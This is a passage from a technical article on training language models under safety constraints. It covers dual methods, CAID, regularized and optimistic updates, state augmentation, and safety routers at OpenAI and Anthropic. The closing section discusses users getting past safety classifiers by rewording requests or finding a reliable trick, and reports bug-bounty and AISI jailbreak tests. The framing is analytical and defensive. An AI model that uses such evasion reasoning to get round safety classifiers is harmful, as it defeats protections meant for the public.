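Here π₀ is the reference model, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising λ gradually moves probability away from harmful responses.

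To see why the tie disappears, suppose every prompt has two possible responses. The A-like response scores 1.0 for helpfulness and has a 4% chance of causing harm, while the B-like response scores 0.6 and causes none. The reference model chooses each half the time, and β = 0.1. The probability p of the A-like response then satisfies

p/(1 − p) = exp(4 − 0.4λ)

Harm is 1.24% at λ = 12 and 0.79% at λ = 13.5. At λ ≈ 12.75, p is exactly ¼ and harm is exactly 1%. The two responses are still equally attractive at λ = 10 before the KL penalty is counted, but the best policy is now to choose each half the time, because any other split adds a KL penalty. Without the penalty, harm would drop from 4% to zero at that multiplier.

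The resulting policy still randomizes, but through the model's ordinary sampling. The company serves one model, whose own harm rate is 1%.

A weaker penalty makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the multiplier. As λ rises, harm falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost across responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. Near the solution in the example, raising λ by one lowers harm by about 0.3 percentage points. With β = 0.01, it lowers harm by about 3 points, and the change in the policy is close to the old jump.

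The penalty also does not help if the network cannot represent the intermediate policies. If training could produce only the two extremes, always A-like or always B-like, they would still tie at some multiplier. The uniqueness result therefore depends on both the penalty and a small ν.

### One-shot dualization

One-shot methods use the formula for the best policy to calculate the multiplier before training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, substitute the formula into the Lagrangian and obtain the dual function directly:

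D(λ) = β · E_x [ ln E_y exp((r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − b))/β) ]

The inner average is over responses from the reference model. The developer samples those responses once, scores them with the reward and cost models, and finds the λ that minimizes D. With one limit, this means finding the lowest point of a convex curve. The developer can reuse the same scores for other limits and other values of β.

Huang and colleagues then train the language model once to maximize r − λc. They take pairs of responses, label one response in each pair as preferred with a probability that depends on the gap between the two values of r − λc, and train on these labels with DPO. For developers without reward and cost models, they offer a variant that first trains one model only for helpfulness and another only for safety, then replaces the reward and cost scores with the change in each response's log-probability under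 these models.

Tests of the method used Alpaca-7B, with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. Each limit set a minimum change in the trained model's average safety score relative to the reference model's, ranging from −1.4 to 5.4 points. The measured gains were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly satisfied the limits.

The prediction may depend on only a few of the sampled responses. With β = 0.1, a response whose combined score is one point higher gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. If scores for a prompt vary by several points, the highest-scoring samples largely determine the estimate. The samples may also omit responses that the reference model rarely produces.

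### Correcting the multiplier with CAID

Because a network may not reproduce the ideal policy, Zhang and colleagues use Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), which trains the model in several rounds. They first train it on the combined score with the one-shot multiplier, then sample its responses and measure the actual gain in safety. They raise the multiplier if the gain is too small, or lower it if the gain is larger than necessary, and train the next round on the new combined score.

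In their main experiment, each round was one pass of DPO over the training data, and the researchers measured safety on 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. Four rounds took about six hours on their hardware, roughly two and a half hours more than the one-shot method with the same amount of DPO training. Most of the extra time was spent generating and scoring responses.

Zhang and colleagues prove bounds for both methods. Let L be the maximum curvature of the dual function and μ its curvature at the best multiplier, and let M now be the largest absolute reward or constraint value. The differences between the trained model's constraint values and the ideal policy's are at most

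one-shot: √(2L(M + β + M‖λ*‖₁)ν)

CAID: 2√((L + L²/μ)(M + β + M‖λ_p‖₁)ν)

where λ* is the best multiplier for the ideal policy and λ_p the best one for the network. The reward bounds also shrink with √ν. Since L is at least μ, the CAID bound is at least twice as large when the two multipliers are similar. These theorems therefore give no reason to expect CAID to meet limits more accurately, and the case for it rests on the experiments.

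The bounds are loose in the two-response example, where M = 1, λ* = 12.75, L = 0.004 and μ = 0.003. If ν = 0.01, the one-shot bound allows harm to differ from the ideal by 3.3 percentage points, and the CAID bound allows about 7.2. Harm in this example can never exceed the 1% limit by more than 3 points, so neither bound rules anything out. Lowering the one-shot bound to 0.1 points would require a ν of about 0.000009. The bounds are loose partly because they use the same M for the reward and the much smaller harm rate.

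The value of ν for a real language model is unknown. Its definition requires the network to approximate every possible policy on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues argue that large networks can approximate very general functions, but their experiments trained only small adapters, which can represent fewer policies than the full network.

### Results for CAID

The main test used the same reference model, dataset and scoring models as Huang and colleagues. The table shows average gains over the reference model on test prompts, with 95% confidence intervals for CAID's safety gains.

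| Required safety gain | Safety gain, CAID | Safety gain, one-shot | Helpfulness gain, CAID | Helpfulness gain, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 (2.75–4.19) | 0.35 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 (2.75–4.19) | 1.88 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 (5.04–6.48) | 2.29 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 (5.45–6.85) | 5.23 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 (6.44–7.84) | 6.50 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 8.73 (8.06–9.40) | 9.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
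| 9 | 11.42 (10.97–11.87) | 9.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

CAID met the limit in six of seven settings, while the one-shot method met it in two. CAID's models were also more helpful in every setting. However, the first two CAID rows contain identical numbers, which would be surprising for separate training runs and may be a reporting error.

The difference in compliance is smaller if the whole confidence interval has to be above the limit. Under this stricter standard, CAID passes in three settings and the one-shot method still passes in two. CAID's lead on helpfulness does not depend on which standard is used.

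The poor one-shot results at low limits also conflict with the original paper, where measured gains closely followed the predictions. Both groups used the same starting model and scores, so the outcome probably depends on training details that neither theory covers. A correctly calculated multiplier may therefore fail to produce a compliant model.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then used CAID to make it more helpful while requiring minimum gains in both harmlessness and humour. The average scores met both minimums in seven of the 14 combinations tested. Some misses were tiny, such as a humour gain of 0.596 where the minimum was 0.6, but with both minimums at 0.2, the model gained 0.133 in harmlessness and only 0.039 in humour. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 in that setting but fell by 0.02 when both minimums were 1.0.

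### Near-feasible is not feasible

These results support single models as a practical option, but most of the theorems guarantee only that any violation is small. A model that causes harm in 1.05% of responses slightly exceeds a 1% limit, which at ten million responses a day means 5,000 harmful responses over the limit.

Zhang and colleagues also used the same cost model for training and for the main evaluation, so a harmful response that it wrongly scores as safe counts as safe in both. When they used GPT-4o-mini to compare responses to 100 harmful prompts, CAID's models received higher safety scores than the one-shot models at every limit. This is useful independent evidence that CAID is safer than the one-shot method, but it does not show that either method keeps harm below a stated rate.

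Huang and colleagues prove that if the cost model's typical error is ε, the true safety gain falls short of the required gain by at most a constant times ε. But they measure ε on responses from the reference model. Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including any that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, so the error on the trained model's responses can be larger.

### Tightening the limit and testing the result

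The usual fix is to train against a stricter limit than the required one, then test the chosen checkpoint on data not used for training or selection. For a single model, the margin between the two limits must cover both the gap between the network and the ideal policy and the uncertainty of the test.

In a problem without a duality gap, the multiplier is approximately the loss in the objective per unit of this margin. Lowering the limit by δ reduces the best achievable objective by at least λ*δ, and the loss per unit grows as the limit gets stricter. In the two-response example, lowering the limit from 1% to 0.8% reduces the objective by at least 12.75 × 0.002 = 0.0255. The exact reduction is 0.026, of which 0.02 is lost helpfulness and the rest is a larger KL penalty.

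CAID's results show how much helpfulness an actual language model can lose when it is trained to exceed a safety requirement. Suppose a developer needs a safety gain of at least 7. The model trained for exactly 7 gained 7.14, but its confidence interval starts at 6.44, so the test cannot confirm that it complies. The model trained for 8 passes because its interval starts at 8.06, but its helpfulness gain is 7.04 instead of 8.63, about 18% less.

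Nobody has measured the constants in the bounds for a large language model, so developers cannot use the theorems to calculate how large the margin should be. The violations in earlier runs are a better guide. If similar models usually violate the limit by up to half a point, the limit used in training should be at least half a point stricter. A very large margin can backfire, because stricter limits lead to larger multipliers, which loosen the bounds.

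Saving several checkpoints helps when the model oscillates around the limit. Of the later COMPAS iterates, 15% complied. If 20 widely spaced checkpoints behaved like independent draws from those iterates, there would be a 96% chance that at least one complied, though the developer would still have to identify it.

Testing all 20 and releasing any that passes creates a new problem. Suppose every checkpoint has a harm rate just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. With independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is

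1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer can avoid this by using one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and a fresh set to test it. For a model with 0.8% harm and a 1% limit, the final test needs about 14,000 responses, as calculated earlier. Testing all 20 checkpoints at a stricter standard would take about 31,000 responses each. If the chosen model fails, the developer must either use new test prompts for the next candidate or count the extra attempt when setting the standard.

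People or a separately developed classifier should judge the responses in this final test, because a wider margin on the cost model's score cannot correct for a kind of harm the model does not detect.

Neither step is enough if the run contains no good intermediate model. In the original A/B example, the developer would still have to release B, which is less helpful than the mixture.

### Equality constraints

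Some requirements set an exact target instead of an upper limit. For example, a developer may want a model to refuse the same share of harmless requests in English and in Hindi. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory of multipliers to such cases. The multiplier for an equality can be positive or negative, because training must correct deviations in both directions.

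Their convergence theorem is about the average Lagrangian value over a run. They note that it does not show that any individual model satisfies the constraints or is close to optimal. They still used single models in their experiments, without averaging or randomizing, and replaced the full optimization in each round with one gradient step.

The single models did well on fairness. On the COMPAS data, Barthakur and Chamon required every group to have the same rate of positive predictions as the whole population. Over ten random splits of the data, this exact requirement produced the smallest differences between groups, though allowing a deviation of 0.0001 produced about the same result. Allowing 0.01 produced noticeably larger differences.

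They also trained networks to solve a physics equation, with the equation and its boundary conditions as constraints. On an easier version, the average error was 0.62%, compared with 2.46% for a method with fixed constraint weights. On a harder version, the errors rose to 30.7% and 56.0%, and both varied widely between runs. A single model can therefore work well without a recovery guarantee, but success on one problem is weak evidence of success on a harder one.

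A developer cannot add a safety margin to an equality constraint, because moving away from the target in either direction violates it. The developer can in practice state a tolerance and test against that instead. If a model refuses 10% of harmless requests in each of two languages, a test with about 15,000 requests per language has an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the two rates are within one percentage point of each other.

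## Algorithms that do without a mixture

A developer who wants neither a mixture nor a search through saved checkpoints can add regularization or optimism to the training algorithm, which damps the oscillation so that the last iterate converges. State augmentation instead lets the multiplier keep rising and falling after the model is deployed.

### Regularization

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add two terms to the Lagrangian. One is τ times the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The other is (τ/2)λ², which discourages large multipliers. The new function has exactly one saddle point, so a tie like the one between checkpoints A and B cannot occur. For single responses with a limit on cost, one step of the method is

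π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 − ητ) · exp(η·(r(x, y) − λ_t·c(x, y)))

λ_{t+1} = (1 − ητ)·λ_t + η·(C(π_t) − b)

The algorithm also keeps the multiplier within a fixed range and every action's probability above a small minimum. Setting τ = 0 gives an ordinary primal-dual method. When τ is positive, each step flattens the policy slightly and shrinks the multiplier by a small fraction.

The A/B example shows how this stops the rotation. Let p again be the probability that the model behaves like A, and let (τ/2)(p − ½)² stand in for the entropy term. If x and y are the distances of p and λ from the regularized solution, a gradient step of size α gives

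x ← (1 − ατ)x − ασy and y ← (1 − ατ)y + ασx

with σ = 0.04 as before. The eigenvalues used to be 1 ± iασ, which made every step move outwards. They are now 1 − ατ ± iασ, with a squared magnitude of (1 − ατ)² + (ασ)². This is below 1 whenever α is less than 2τ/(τ² + σ²), so with small enough steps the path spirals into the solution.

However, the regularized solution breaks the limit. Once the multiplier stops moving, its shrinkage must exactly offset the violation, so

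C(π) − b = τλ

The multiplier in the example is about 10. With τ = 0.001, the final model causes 2% harm, one percentage point over the limit. With τ = 0.0001, the excess is only 0.1 points, but the damping is weaker. Even at the best step size, the distance to the solution halves about every 2,200 steps for the larger τ and every 220,000 for the smaller one, so making the excess ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

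Ding and colleagues face the same trade-off in general. Their measure of distance from the regularized solution shrinks by a factor of e^(−ητ) per step until it reaches a floor proportional to η/τ. To bring the last policy within ε of both the best reward and the limit, they set τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴. This takes on the order of 1/(ητ) = 1/ε⁶ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

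They also prove that training against a slightly stricter limit can remove the remaining violation. In the example, a developer who uses τ = 0.0001 and trains against a limit of 0.9% gets a model with almost exactly 1% harm.

Another way to remove the bias is to shrink τ and the step size during training, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) do in *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees*. With high probability, their policies converge to the true optimum, and the error exceeds ε in at most about 1/ε⁷ episodes. That bound also grows with the 25th power of the number of steps per episode, so it proves convergence but is too large to use for planning a training run.

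### Optimism

Optimism damps the rotation without moving the solution. The algorithm replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which adds the latest change in the gradient and so serves as a guess at the next one. If v_t is the violation at step t, the multiplier update becomes

λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t + η·(2v_t − v_{t−1}))

Suppose a model still exceeds its harm limit, but the violation has just fallen from 1.0 to 0.4 percentage points. An ordinary method would keep raising the multiplier until the violation reached zero, by which time the multiplier would be too high. The optimistic method updates the multiplier using 2 × 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.2 points instead of 0.4, so the multiplier is already falling.

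Ding and colleagues write the method as a prediction followed by a correction. For a variable z that training tries to increase along its gradient g, the two steps are

z_t = ẑ_t + α·g(z_{t−1})

ẑ_{t+1} = ẑ_t + α·g(z_t)

The first line predicts the next position from the previous gradient. The second returns to the base point ẑ_t and takes the real step from there, using the gradient at the predicted position. When the variables are unconstrained, this is equivalent to using 2g_t − g_{t−1}.

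In the A/B example without regularization, the largest eigenvalue of the optimistic update has a squared magnitude of

(1 + √(1 − 4α²σ²))/2

for ασ up to ½, which is always below 1. At ασ = 0.1, one full circle takes about 62 steps and ends 27% closer to the solution, whereas the ordinary method ended 37% further away. After 1,000 steps, the distance is 0.6% of what it was at the start.

For constrained Markov decision processes, Ding and colleagues prove that the distance to the set of solutions shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, far more slowly than 1/ε⁶. However, this factor can be extremely close to 1. The guaranteed shrinkage per step is proportional to the cube of the rarest starting state's probability, divided by the number of state-action pairs. With 100 equally likely states and ten actions, that is one part in a billion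 before counting the other constants. The proof requires every state to be a possible starting state and all optimal policies to visit the states equally often.

In a small experiment with the same step size for every method, the ordinary method kept oscillating and its last policy broke the limit. The regularized and optimistic methods both met the limit at the end. The regularized method oscillated at first, then settled at a slightly lower reward than the optimistic method, which hardly oscillated.

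### From 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε²

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues substantially reduced the number of steps while keeping both regularization terms. In their two-loop method, the inner loop trains the policy nearly to its optimum before each multiplier update, as multi-shot methods do. Entropy breaks ties between policies just as a KL penalty does, so ordinary gradient descent on the multiplier converges. The algorithm then trains a policy for the final multiplier and returns it. The full method takes about 1/ε² policy-gradient evaluations.

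The single-loop version takes just one policy step per multiplier update. If the multiplier moves slowly, the previous policy is already close to the best one for the new multiplier, and a single step almost catches up. Near the target, each step roughly squares the policy's error, so K steps raise it to the power 2^K. The total number of evaluations is of order

1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K)

This rate requires a warm start, in which the algorithm solves the first inner problem accurately before the multiplier begins to move.

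| Method | Order | Evaluations at ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | 1/ε⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ | 10 billion |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step, warm start | 1/ε^3.5 | 10 million |
| Lu and colleagues, two policy steps, warm start | 1/ε^2.75 | 320,000 |
| Lu and colleagues, full inner loop | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

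All of these results assume exact gradients and a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin. Many earlier proofs also assumed coverage, meaning that the process can start in any state. Language-model training violates this assumption because every response starts from a prompt, not partway through. Lu and colleagues do not need coverage. They list it as an assumption of the 1/ε⁶ result, but Ding and colleagues say their regularized method does not need it.

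The rates in the table apply to problems small enough to store a separate probability for every action in every state. Lu and colleagues extend their rate to policies built from a fixed set of features, but the features must represent the value of each action to within about ε⁴, or about 0.0001 for ε = 0.1. They also compared the single-loop method with five others on a small problem, tuning each by grid search. It reached the solution fastest and did not oscillate. They leave large-scale tests to future work.

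Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of exact gradients in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm learns about the environment by acting in it, and encourages exploration by overestimating the value of actions it has rarely tried. Researchers also call this optimism, but it doesn't involve predicting gradients. The guarantees hold when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and also for more general classes of value functions.

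For problems with small tables of states and actions, the number of episodes needed falls from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶. The improvement comes mainly from the relation C(π) − b = τλ. Because λ provably has an upper bound that does not depend on ε, τ can shrink in proportion to ε instead of ε².

If the policy class cannot represent the ideal updates, the final error has a floor proportional to the cube root of the misfit, so lowering the floor tenfold requires reducing the misfit a thousandfold. In an exactly solvable synthetic problem, regularization greatly reduced the oscillation over 15,000 updates. Extending the method to neural networks is future work.

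### The optimistic method for language models

Li and colleagues developed an optimistic primal-dual method for language models. They prove that when the method optimizes over all policies, its last iterate converges to the solution, with the error shrinking by a constant factor ρ < 1 each round. The result requires bounded scores, a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin, and a reference model that gives every possible response a probability of at least p_min.

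Language models formally satisfy the last condition, but their p_min is extremely small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 500 tokens, at least one response must have a probability below 10⁻²³⁰⁰.

For a real network, the proof shows only that the last iterate ends up near the solution. After t rounds, the distance is at most

constant · ρ^(t−1) + 2·(1 − ρ^t)/(1 − ρ) · gap

where the gap is the error from approximate updates in each round, which also depends on p_min. The first term vanishes with more training but the second does not. If ρ = 0.99, the second term approaches 200 times the gap, so even small errors per round can leave the final model far from the solution.

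Li and colleagues first tested the method on a problem with two possible responses. The more helpful response may appear at most 30% of the time, and the reference model already produces it that often, so the reference model is already the best policy. With step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary method kept oscillating and the optimistic one converged. The KL penalty, at β = 0.05, was too weak to damp the ordinary method at that step size. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that the ordinary method would also converge, though more slowly than the optimistic one, if both step sizes were below about 0.05/0.21 ≈ 0.24.

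They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They updated the policy with standard PPO and made only the multiplier optimistic, applying 2g_t − g_{t−1} to its logarithm. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilize the ordinary method. The optimistic run met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary run became less safe by the end. The optimistic model also had better average helpfulness and safety scores on the test prompts.

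This experiment shows that optimism tolerates aggressive step sizes, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned ordinary run. It also doesn't test the full algorithm from the theorem, which predicts the next policy as well. In the A/B example without a KL penalty, making only the multiplier optimistic cuts the outward drift at ασ = 0.1 from 37% per circle to about 0.3%. A very weak KL penalty would then be enough to make the run settle.

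### State augmentation

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the policy may have to keep switching. They train a single policy that takes the current multiplier as an extra input, alongside the state. Training works as follows:

1. Sample a state and a multiplier λ from a chosen range.
2. Use r − λ(c − b) as the reward.
3. Train the policy to maximize this reward with any reinforcement-learning algorithm.

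The multiplier follows no update rule during training, and the policy simply learns how to respond to each value. The updates begin after release:

1. Start with λ = 0.
2. Run the policy with this λ for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch, and measure the average cost.
3. Set λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average cost − b)).
4. Repeat the last two steps for as long as the system is in service.

The network's parameters no longer change, but its behaviour does because its input changes.

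Theorem 1 of the paper assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, that the cost in any step differs from its limit by at most a constant B, and that the measured averages are unbiased estimates of the policy's true long-run averages. Under these assumptions, the average cost over the whole deployment converges to a level within the limit with probability one, which means in almost every individual deployment and not just on average over many. The theorem does not guarantee that the cost stays within the limit on any particular day. The expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best achievable value.

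Suppose a model has learned to behave like A when λ is below 10 and like B when λ is above 10, and each epoch covers 1,000 requests. With η = 30, the multiplier goes through the same sequence as in the earlier training run, but now with real users. For the first twelve epochs, the model behaves like A and gives 480 harmful responses, while the limit allows 120. After that, it behaves like A in one epoch out of four, and the total never exceeds the limit by more than 360 responses. If the developer starts the multiplier at 9.9, the maximum excess falls to 30.

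A smaller step size η gives a tighter bound on lost reward but a slower start. If B, the largest gap between a checkpoint's average harm and the limit, is 0.03, reducing η from 30 to 3 lowers the bound from 0.0135 to 0.00135. With η at 3, however, a multiplier that starts at zero takes 112 epochs to pass 10, and the excess reaches 3,360 harmful responses.

This process doesn't produce a single fixed policy, because freezing the multiplier would leave the company with either A or B. The multiplier tracks how much harm has occurred so far, and the model needs that information to determine when to switch. If only one policy is best at the optimal multiplier, the policies converge to it, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that state augmentation would then still work but is unnecessary.

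They tested the method on a larger version of their monitoring problem, in which an agent moves around a square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, they ran the policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers during each run. All 100 runs met all four requirements.

A live multiplier also adapts when the traffic changes. If A's harm doubled to 8%, as in the earlier example, each epoch with A would raise the multiplier by 2.1, and each epoch with B would still lower it by 0.3. The model would then behave like A in one epoch out of eight, even if the developer never noticed the change.

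### Why harm must be measured during deployment

The multiplier can adapt only if the company keeps measuring harm. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that a policy whose input depends on past rewards still needs rewards after training, even if its parameters are fixed, whereas an ordinary policy does not. They discuss agents that keep a running total of their rewards, but the same reasoning applies to a multiplier because each update depends on the latest measured cost.

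In the paper's example, an agent with two objectives first receives 4 points for one of them at random, then chooses which objective gets 4 more. Its score is the lower of the two totals. An agent that can see the first reward always picks the other objective and scores 4. An agent that can't see the first reward picks the same objective half the time and scores 0, so it averages 2.

A learned reward model can replace missing measurements, but it may predict only the average. In a second version of the example, the reward model predicts 2 points for each objective after the random step, whichever one received the 4. An agent trained on true rewards and deployed with this model again averages 2. If the agent had also trained with the reward model, it would have chosen a different route that guarantees a score of 3. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend that developers who will rely on a reward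 model in deployment also use it in training.

For a language model, the cost model could score responses after release. The theorem allows random error in these scores but not systematic error. Suppose the cost model misses a fifth of harmful responses and has no false alarms. The multiplier would hold the measured rate of harmful responses at 1%, but the true rate would be 1.25%.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the cost model wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, the measured rate stays above the 1% limit even when the model always behaves like B. The multiplier then rises without end, and users never get the more helpful behaviour. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model was only about 85% accurate, so a developer would have to use human judgements to correct for its errors before using it this way.

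Human reviewers could instead judge a random sample of responses. With 1,000 responses per epoch and a harm rate of 1%, their estimate of that rate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over many updates if the reviewers make no systematic errors.

A policy can also take the total violation so far as an input, as Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) propose in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*. An action that moves this total from z to z′ incurs a penalty of Φ(z′) − Φ(z). The function Φ is zero for negative z, quadratic from 0 to W, and linear with slope Λ above W. When z is between 0 and W, a small further violation is penalized at a rate of Λz/W. This rate works like a multiplier with step size Λ/W, except that it never exceeds Λ.

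Yu and colleagues prove that after T steps, the total violation and the total loss of reward are both at most of order √T, so the average violation shrinks like 1/√T. The total z can fall below zero, so a long safe period can offset later harm. A multiplier that cannot go below zero limits this offsetting. Their algorithm works only with small tables of states and actions, and its computation grows as T^(5/2).

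### What each method asks of a language-model developer

Regularization is the easiest change. Developers already use a KL penalty, which pulls the policy towards a reference model, whereas entropy regularization would pull it towards random text. The only new step is to shrink the multiplier slightly at each update, but the developer then has to train against a stricter limit to allow for an excess of τλ.

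Making the multiplier optimistic requires storing only one extra number, the previous violation, but it amplifies noise. In a batch of 512 responses with 1% harm, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. The optimistic estimate, 2v_t − v_{t−1}, has five times the variance when the batches are independent, which raises the standard error to 0.98 points. Most of the extra noise cancels at the next step, when the algorithm subtracts the same measurement, so the effect is mainly short-term jitter. Li and colleagues' full method also needs a predicted policy, which means keeping a second copy of the parameters and generating responses from it.

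The two-loop method needs the fewest policy steps in theory, but it must train the model almost to convergence for every multiplier. CAID has a similar structure and used only four rounds, which is practical if the initial multiplier is close to the right value. If it starts far off, a single-loop method will probably need less compute.

State augmentation takes the most work, because one model must learn to behave well across a range of multipliers and the company must measure harm for as long as the model is in service. If the model gives ten million responses a day, checking a random 1% means judging 100,000 a day.

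The original reason for state augmentation is also weaker for language models, because a KL penalty normally gives each multiplier a single best policy. In the earlier two-response example, a live multiplier would settle near 12.75, and the model would hardly change from day to day. A fixed multiplier of 12.75 would work as well until the traffic changed, so the main reason to keep the multiplier live is to respond to traffic changes.

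A live multiplier also makes testing before release harder. The developer tests only one model with any of the training methods, but state augmentation requires testing the model at every multiplier it might receive, including zero, where it has learned to ignore harm. In the two-response example, setting a minimum multiplier of 12 would keep harm at or below 1.24% on the tested traffic, and the multiplier could still rise if requests became more dangerous.

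## How AI companies switch between models for safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both run products that can switch to a second model for safety reasons, based on the content of the request. A classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each request, flags the ones that look risky, and a different model answers those. A random mixture ignores content, so a question about nerve agents is as likely to reach the more harmful model as a question about cooking.

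### The harm rate of a routed system

Suppose a share d of requests is dangerous and the rest cannot lead to harm. The classifier fails to flag a share m of the dangerous requests (its miss rate) and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Given a dangerous request, the main model responds harmfully with probability h_main and the fallback model with probability h_fall. The system's harm rate is then

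H = d·[m·h_main + (1 − m)·h_fall]

and the share of traffic that goes to the fallback model is

d·(1 − m) + (1 − d)·f

False alarms do not affect harm in this formula. Their cost is that users with harmless requests get the less helpful model.

Checkpoint A is the main model and checkpoint B is the fallback. Suppose 4% of requests are dangerous, and A always responds to them harmfully while B never does. The harm rate is then 4% × m, where m is the miss rate, or the share of dangerous requests that go to A. A 1% limit on the harm rate therefore allows a miss rate of up to 25%. The table compares several arrangements, assuming that A is 0.4 more helpful than B on every request.

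| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 0% | 4% | 1.00 |
| Random mixture, A a quarter of the time | 25% | 75% | 1% | 0.70 |
| Router with a weak classifier | 25% | 5% | 1% | 0.97 |
| Router with a cautious classifier | 5% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| B alone | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.60 |

The random mixture works like a classifier that flags 75% of all requests at random. A real classifier with the same miss rate does better if it flags fewer than 75% of harmless requests, which is very easy to achieve.

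Real fallback models also give some harmful responses. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, the main model would respond harmfully to half of them and the fallback model to a tenth, and the classifier misses 5% of them. Then 0.12% of all requests get a harmful response, compared with 0.5% without routing. Only about a fifth of those responses come from requests the classifier missed. A perfect classifier would lower the rate to 0.10%, whereas halving the fallback model's harm rate would lower it to about 0.07%.

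The miss rate also depends on the user. If each rewording of a dangerous request had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, a user who tried ten rewordings would get at least one through 40% of the time, compared with 94% for the A/B mixture. But if a user learns a trick that reliably fools the classifier, the miss rate for that user's requests is close to 100%, and the router adds almost no protection beyond the main model's own.

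### OpenAI's safety router

OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT in September 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the router could switch mid-chat to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The router chose a model separately for each message, and any switch away from the default was temporary.

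Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who did not ask could be switched to a different model without realizing it. Digitpatrox reported in *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* that users could not turn the routing off.

Until October, when a user seemed to be in acute distress, OpenAI's router passed that part of the chat to a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) announced that GPT-5 Instant would answer instead if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning. OpenAI made the change, with advice from mental health experts, to give users in distress a helpful response more quickly. In the formula, this changes h_fall but not the miss rate. The document gives no harm rate for either destination, so outsiders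 cannot tell from it how much the change helped.

OpenAI was also building a system to route by user instead of by message. It would predict whether a user was under 18 and give minors a more protected version of ChatGPT. When the prediction was uncertain, the user would get the under-18 version, and adults could verify their age to leave it. With this default, more adults get the restricted version by mistake, but fewer minors get the adult version.

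The document describes OpenAI's approach as of October 2025. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.5, so a different model may now answer people in distress, and ChatGPT may no longer switch message by message.

### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a similar system for dangerous knowledge. Anthropic judged that the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology could help malicious users cause serious harm. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation (using Claude's output to train a competing model). Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered the flagged requests, and Anthropic notified users whenever this happened. A small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

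The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If a session has ten requests and the classifier flags each one independently, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of requests. The average also covers different groups of users. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might rarely have used Fable 5 at work, while a novelist might never have seen a switch.

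Anthropic deliberately tuned the classifiers to flag too much. Even a fairly accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 0.5% of harmless requests, about 84% of flagged requests are harmless. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy".

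Anthropic's tests suggest that its classifiers miss few harmful cybersecurity requests. In one set of tests, Fable 5 was set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to another model, and it made no progress on the hacking tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. A separate bug bounty tested evasion and, in more than 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak (a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour). The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

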